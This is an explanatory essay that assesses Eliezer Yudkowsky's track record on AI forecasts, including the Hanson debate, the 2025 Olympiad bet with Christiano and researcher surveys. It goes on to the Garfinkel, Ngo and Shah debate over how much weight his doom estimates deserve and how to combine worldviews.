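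Yudkowsky himself says he did better. One of his main examples is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at Go without studying human games. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools. Yudkowsky's other main example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He recalls having argued that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", and he thinks GPT-3 turned out simpler and more general than even he had predicted. 1a3orn searched the debate for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did say in the debate that a human-level AI could learn many different jobs, but he didn't clearly say that its design would be simple.

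Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to transform the world gradually, thinks Hanson looks better on whether progress would be smooth and spread across many competitors, and Yudkowsky looks better on whether general methods would beat task-specific engineering. On timing, he finds Hanson's forecast "particularly crazy". Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human level in the previous 20 years. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, while Claire Cardie and Peter Norvig said 20% for language. At a constant pace, a field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years would take 400 years in total to reach human level, and Christiano puts Hanson's resulting timeline at about 300 years. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten analogy puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied, and it solved nine.

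Christiano's split verdict seems to deserve more weight than any overall one, because the questions are so different. Hanson had the better picture of how companies would build AI, but Yudkowsky was much closer on when they would build it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson's present disagreement about danger is partly about what "doom" means. 1a3orn put Hanson's estimate of doom below 1%, but a commenter recalled him giving about a 30% chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Hanson may not regard a future that belongs to our machine descendants as doom. In the comments on *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, readers suggest that he would start to worry only if someone persuaded him to track a different measure or to expect machines to take over most jobs sooner.

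### What AI researchers expected

Nobody in the thread produced a survey to support the claim that in 1999 almost everyone but Yudkowsky gave AGI a 0% chance of arriving in the 2020s, so the 0% figure is a guess. In the early 1970s the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked about sixty computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Their answers divided roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer, and 50 years would have meant the early 2020s. Opinion may well have become more pessimistic by 1999, after decades of disappointment, and the answers Hanson collected are consistent with that.

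Large surveys of machine-learning researchers began only in 2016. That year Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. When the team repeated the survey in 2023, the 50% date was 2047. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that other people's dates keep moving toward his.

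Yudkowsky's lead over the more careful forecasters is small, though. In 2021 he attacked a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had used comparisons with the brain to estimate that transformative AI would probably arrive around 2050. He wrote in response that his own behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". One reader took this to imply a median of about 2040, but Cotra's report already gave roughly a 25% chance of transformative AI by then. If that reading is right, the arrival of such AI by 2040 would favour Yudkowsky over Cotra by only two to one.

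Some of the people closest to him did at least as well. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Yudkowsky's contemporaries gave it no chance. Bostrom was also right in his exchange with Yudkowsky that year about machine morality. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

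Yudkowsky credits two others with bold predictions that came true. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, bet that deep learning would work at all. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, foresaw that simply enlarging networks would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky had been dismissive of that approach.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one clear test, which was whether an AI would reach gold standard at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad sets school pupils six very hard problems, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

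In July 2025 an AI reached the standard. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's system solved five problems within the time limit and that the Olympiad's graders gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. Christiano conceded the main bet, but his doubts about the hardest problem held up, since both systems failed on problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

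Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours him by two to one. Had no AI won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one. Christiano had warned that the question tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. Even so, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

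Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's, but it looks less impressive beside other people's. Christiano believed that most deep-learning practitioners would have gone higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. One commenter said 30%, and another found a new play-money market on the question at 58% and bet it down to 40%. Even at 40%, the market's amateur traders gave what happened two and a half times the probability Yudkowsky did.

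### The disputed questions in late 2026

The Olympiad results also bear on the older argument about general and specialised systems. Yudkowsky expected general methods to win, and so far they have. In 2024 DeepMind reached only silver standard, using two specialised programs that took up to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages. A year later its system read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said that its model used only general-purpose techniques.

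The evidence on data and computing power still favours Hanson. DeepMind gave its system high-quality solutions to learn from and hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. It also used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, so the method started from human knowledge but did not rely on it alone. In 2022 Christiano predicted that big models would stay ahead while computing budgets and teams kept growing, and that has held through 2026.

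Hanson also looks better on the number of leading developers. Yudkowsky had imagined one small team pulling far ahead of everyone else, but two companies reached the same Olympiad score in the same week. OpenAI listed nearly 300 contributors to GPT-4, its 2023 model. One commenter had expected teams of about ten to keep advancing the state of the art. He accepted that list as evidence against his view, but still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders.

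How quickly AI will go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman is still unknown. As of December 2026, no AI has done so within days. Yudkowsky's account allows for many years of ordinary progress before a sudden jump, so gradual progress up to now counts only mildly against him. But Christiano pointed out in 2021 that if the gradual and sudden views predict the same near future, Yudkowsky can't later cite that future as support for his own view.

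The timeline forecasts can be only partly judged so far. AI has advanced far too quickly for Hanson's forecast of centuries to remain plausible, while Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Legg's of 2028 are still ahead. People may never agree on the year AGI arrived, because they already disagree about what would count as AGI.

The chance of extinction is the least settled question. In both surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave about a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while Yudkowsky puts the chance close to 100%. Hanson's better record on gradual progress doesn't show which estimate is right, because AI that improves gradually and is developed by many companies could still end in catastrophe.

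## What a forecasting record implies for deference

Even if Yudkowsky had forecast better than all his contemporaries, a reader would still have to decide which of his judgments to defer to, because finding a neglected danger and estimating its probability accurately are different skills. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Richard Ngo called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but denied that this gave his credences unusual weight. Garfinkel added that by 2022 their community had largely stopped asking whether to take AI risk seriously. The main open question was how large the risk is, and the difference between 5% and 99% matters a great deal.

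Ngo thought Garfinkel viewed deference too narrowly, as a way to get better probabilities for a few well-defined questions. He argued that a new field has so many possible ideas that the main thing to learn from other people is which ones deserve attention. He also believed that a few people produce most of the important ideas. He thought some people already relied on Yudkowsky too heavily, but that most effective altruists should give his views considerably more weight, after allowing for his overconfidence.

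The same distinction applies to the reply to Garfinkel's magnetic-storm example, which is that choosing to publish the right ideas shows good judgement about what is important. That seems right, but it is mainly a reason to look closely at the next problem Yudkowsky picks, because someone can choose the most important problem and still overestimate the chance of disaster tenfold.

### Ngo and Shah on whether the numbers matter

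Rohin Shah thought Ngo's answer suited researchers, whose job is to come up with new ideas, better than people who have to make decisions now. He argued that the specific probabilities matter to a funder deciding whether to move nearly all the money for biosecurity (preventing catastrophic pandemics) to AI, or to someone choosing what newcomers to the field read first.

Ngo replied that few decisions are both that simple and that sensitive. Suppose Yudkowsky says 90% where 45% would be right. He would do badly under a scoring rule, perhaps badly enough to rank below the typical effective altruist. But someone deciding whether to fund alignment research faces so much other uncertainty that a factor of two should rarely change the decision. Another commenter doubted that this holds in fields such as nuclear policy, where there are arguments that each available strategy could itself lead to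 war.

Shah thought the differences were far larger than twofold. He took Yudkowsky's probability of doom from AI to be about 99.99%. Preventing extinction by pandemic matters only if AI does not kill everyone anyway, so that probability reduces the value of the work 10,000-fold. Shah's own probability was below 50%, which reduces the value less than twofold. He also guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, while Shah would say more than 50%.

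The biosecurity example shows why Ngo's factor of two ("twice too high") can mislead. The value of biosecurity work depends on the chance of surviving AI, which is one minus the chance of doom. Halving a moderate chance of doom, such as 10%, raises that value by about 6%, but halving a near-certain one, such as 99.99%, raises it about 5,000-fold.

Shah had the 99.99% figure second-hand. Another participant explained that Yudkowsky uses it for the chance of doom "without miracles", which assumes that none of his claims is too pessimistic, and guessed that his overall estimate was around 95%. At 95%, the value of biosecurity work falls twentyfold, so the gap with Shah shrinks to between ten and twenty times, which is still much more than two.

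Ngo also objected that Shah was using only part of Yudkowsky's view. If Yudkowsky thinks doom is nearly certain, he probably also thinks extra money for AI safety would achieve very little. A funder who accepts both beliefs has less reason to move the money. Shah answered that some expensive projects look worthwhile on Yudkowsky's view, such as paying relevant people millions of dollars to spend a week engaging with the arguments.

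They then argued about an odder example, an organisation to improve Yudkowsky's health and project management. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would expect to reduce existential risk by perhaps ten percentage points if he had more energy, and would expect no more than 0.01 points from the rest of the field. That would make the organisation 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Shah himself would put it at 10 to 100 times less important. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much, and Shah conceded that these numbers were second-hand too.

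Ngo offered a different calculation. He assumed that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right, and supposed that Yudkowsky gives them 90% and he himself 10%. Trusting one man completely instead of the other would change the value ninefold, but nobody had proposed that. Suppose instead that a reader halves Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gives the other 70% to researchers who agree with Ngo:

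0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

With no special weight on Yudkowsky the figure is 0.1, so the extra deference only about doubles the organisation's value.

Shah called Ngo's method "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". If one person gives a 70% chance that the supporters of deworming programmes are right and another gives 50%, then under this method their estimates of how deworming compares with giving poor people cash differ by a factor of only 1.4. The method also seems to imply that if a project's critics give it a 10% chance of being right, it can be at most about ten times as good as a project they approve of.

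Ngo and Shah were measuring different things. Ngo's 0.205 measures how one project's value changes with the weight on Yudkowsky, if everyone agrees what the project would achieve should he be right. In Shah's examples, people disagree about that. Suppose Yudkowsky expects a project to reduce risk by ten percentage points and everyone else expects 0.001 points. With 30% of the weight on him, the average is about three points, or 3,000 times what the others expect. With only 1% on him, it is still about 100 times. Shah is right that the weights and estimates can matter enormously when people average them, but a method is poor if it lets whoever makes the largest claim decide almost everything.

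### Following advice instead of averaging estimates

Ngo proposed instead to work out which policies follow from each worldview and then find a compromise between them. Shah restated this as choosing a panel of people, giving each a weight, and dividing resources among their preferred policies in proportion to those weights. He thought this was reasonable and agreed that most of his own calculations did not apply to it. If Yudkowsky's worldview has 20% of the weight, it gets 20% of the money, however much good Yudkowsky claims the money would do. Shah added that the weights still matter, since lowering one from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

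They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ngo wanted to judge people by how well their past advice would have worked, and to treat their forecasts as a rough guide to that. He imagined a Kurzweil who correctly foresees that computing power will drive AI but believes that individuals cannot affect the future. This Kurzweil would give useless advice despite his excellent forecasts. Overconfidence, though, may do little harm to advice, because someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance within a decade will probably recommend the same work as someone who gives it 50%.

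Shah thought past advice would be the better test if anyone could measure it. Both gave informal marks out of ten.

| What to judge a person by | How easy it is to judge (Shah) | How well it tracks future impact (Shah) | How well it tracks future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for getting the direction right |
| Coherence of their worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
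| How their past advice would have worked out | 1 | 7 | No mark given |

Ngo thought Yudkowsky's advice was easy to judge, because it mainly led people to start technical work on alignment much earlier. Shah agreed that the effect was probably good, but was less sure of its size. Several machine-learning researchers had dismissed the subject to him as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". Bostrom might have written *Superintelligence* anyway, and Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric might have led people to work on the wrong problems.

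Ngo and Shah were closer to agreement by the end. Ngo said he had always accepted that deference matters to people making decisions now, and had denied only that it should depend much on exact credences. Shah agreed that being right about the direction is more informative than being well calibrated. They still disagreed about whether doubling a worldview's weight from 10% to 20% is a big change. Ngo thought it would make little difference to alignment funding, since the field did not know how to use more money. Shah pointed out that it would also send twice as many newcomers into that worldview's research programmes.

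Three weeks after Garfinkel's essay, Ngo published a fuller account, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He argues that people who cannot merge several worldviews into one should combine the policies those worldviews recommend, rather than their credences. In one of his examples, a student is thinking of applying to MIT. One adviser thinks she will probably get in and regret going, while another thinks she will almost certainly be rejected but would love it. With illustrative numbers, the first adviser forecasts a 90% chance of something worth −1, for an expected value of −0.9, and the second forecasts a 10% chance of something worth +9, for an expected value of +0.9. Averaging the probabilities and the values separately gives a 50% chance of something worth +4. The resulting expected value of +2 is higher than either adviser's estimate, and neither adviser would tell her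 to put much effort into applying.

Ngo proposes a kind of parliament of worldviews. Each worldview gets votes according to how useful its advice has been, and those votes go toward the decisions that matter most under that worldview. Yudkowsky's worldview might then influence what promising new researchers study without controlling the biosecurity budget.

Ngo admits that compromises between policies are harder to compute than averages, and that advice leaves less evidence than predictions do. He also admits that ideal bargaining would require the worldviews to understand one another very well, which is the work he was trying to avoid. He replies that people have good intuitions about fair compromise, and that in practice there are nearly always more than two options. In the earlier exchange, he had joked that Yudkowsky was probably the person he trusted most on the theory of such bargaining,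 so perhaps everyone should defer to Yudkowsky on how much weight to give his views.

The proposal suits a foundation better than a person. A foundation can split its budget, but someone choosing between a career in AI policy and one in biosecurity mostly has to pick one, and Garfinkel had such people in mind. The claim that overconfidence barely affects advice also holds only while the ranking of options stays the same, and the ranking may differ between a 99.99% and a 50% chance of doom.

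One reader of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* on LessWrong thought the approach went in "totally the wrong direction". This reader argued that most worldviews yield strong predictions about only a few things, so they conflict less often than Ngo supposes. The comparison with Hanson gives this some support. Someone could follow Hanson on how companies would build AI and Yudkowsky on how soon it might come, without needing a parliament. But the argument does not help with the probability of extinction, about which Yudkowsky and his critics all make strong claims.

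### The best forecaster and the average

Even a forecaster who beats every other individual can lose to their average. Suppose three events all happen, and three people had given them these probabilities:

| | First event | Second event | Third event | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 90% | 20% | 0.162 |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 80% | 0.144 |
| Carla | 20% | 90% | 80% | 0.144 |
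| Average | 67% | 67% | 60% | 0.267 |

Anna beats Ben and Carla, but the evidence favours the average over her by about 1.6 to one. Each person made one bad mistake, on a different event, and averaging reduced the effect of all three. If they had all made the same mistake, averaging would not have helped. Showing that Yudkowsky beat Kurzweil, Hanson and everyone else individually would therefore not refute Garfinkel, whose suggested alternative is the average view of smart people who have studied the question.

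Yudkowsky's chief defender in the thread came close to accepting this. For the years after 2014, the defender listed him only as one of ten people among whom to split deference. If Yudkowsky says 99% and the other nine say 10%, the average is about 19%, which is nearly double their estimate but still far closer to it than to his. The size of the panel matters more here than his rank within it, since on a panel of a hundred he would raise the average only to about 11%.

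Choosing that panel is hard because no well-informed group is free of selection bias. People who already find the arguments frightening are more likely to spend years on them, as Garfinkel notes, so the average specialist may be too worried. A wider panel brings in people who have hardly thought about the question. Ngo remarked that experts reason much less coherently outside the conventional bounds of their field, and gave machine-learning researchers talking about AGI as an example.

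Members of a panel also influence one another. One commenter wanted more attention paid to Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who came to the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached a similar probability of doom for similar reasons. Another replied that Soares probably wouldn't have become director if he had disagreed with Yudkowsky. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) that if a guru's followers would believe whatever he believed, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Soares is not that kind of follower, so his agreement is some evidence, though weaker than agreement from someone who had never read Yudkowsky.

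The same problem affects the numbers people report. Some people report an inside view, based only on their own model, and others report an all-things-considered view that already accounts for disagreement. Suppose nine researchers have inside views of 10% and a tenth has 90%, for an average of 18%. If the nine move halfway towards the tenth and report 50%, the average of the reports is 54%. A reader who weights the ten reports equally then gives the tenth researcher's inside view more than half the total weight. Ngo worried about a related kind of circular deference, in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring, while critics pick apart the few who say what their own models imply. A panel's average is much more useful when its members say which kind of number they are giving.

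### Modesty and its critics

The dispute is part of an older one about how far anyone should trust their own judgement against that of equally competent people. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that on virtually all questions people should adopt the consensus of the relevant experts and count their own opinion as only one among many. Yudkowsky took the other side in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published within weeks of Lewis's essay. He argues that whole institutions can keep making a mistake when nobody inside them gains by correcting it. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, which he thinks he correctly judged to be creating too little money. He concludes that people should ask, field by field, whether the experts have any incentive to be right.

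Early work on AI risk fits Yudkowsky's argument well, since Karnofsky found that the experts he had trusted had not begun to think about the danger. A reader in 2000 who deferred strictly to experts would have ignored the subject. The argument is weaker now, because many capable people have studied the question for years and still disagree with Yudkowsky's probability estimate.

Modesty has a drawback even when the experts are good. Ngo points out that if many other people seem as trustworthy as you, averaging their opinions with yours leaves yours with almost no influence on any important decision. Lewis accepts this, but Ngo thinks most people will find it hard to believe, and expects people to do better in the long run by developing one worldview they understand thoroughly.

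Deferring to Yudkowsky is not modest in Lewis's sense. *Epistemic deference*, a note on Issa Rice's website, observes that a modest person averages the views of those around them, while a deferential person can pick one authority and so end up quite immodest. A newcomer who adopts Yudkowsky's 99% because he seems brilliant is humble about her own judgement but rejects that of nearly everyone else who has studied the problem.

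### Judging people and judging arguments

Several readers of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* thought Garfinkel should have discussed Yudkowsky's arguments rather than his record. Ngo recommended reading Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky instead. He worried that any essay on how far to trust someone affects that person's status, and that readers would take away little more than "trust this person less". Another commenter was surprised that the forum's rules allowed the post, and argued that people should be free to be confidently wrong about a speculative idea without everyone reading their later work in light of that mistake. A third replied that banning such posts would do more harm.

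Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts: the arguments they exchange, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past success. Past success is especially useful because a novice can sometimes check it without expertise. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse comes on the predicted day. Nobody could check Yudkowsky's main forecast afterwards, and his record on easier questions is short.

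The MIRI employee in the thread concluded that readers must rely mostly on the quality of Yudkowsky's reasoning. Nobody can run simple experiments on AGI, so ignoring the arguments would mean throwing away most of the evidence. That is a good reply to judging by records alone, which Garfinkel did not propose. He told Ngo that people form their views through a mixture of arguments and deference, and that both deserve discussion. A reader with only a few hours has to rely partly on other people, and if she relies on Yudkowsky, she is better off knowing about his mistakes. The philosopher David Thorstad linked to Garfinkel's essay in a series on epistemics in December 2025.

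One participant complained that by presenting himself as the responsible adult, Yudkowsky was in effect telling people to defer to him. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky doesn't want deference, citing his essay "AGI Ruin", where he writes that the field needs people who could have written that document themselves, unprompted. The commenter explained that if everyone waits for Yudkowsky's insights, he becomes the bottleneck, and Yudkowsky believes humanity then dies. The first participant called these good counterpoints.
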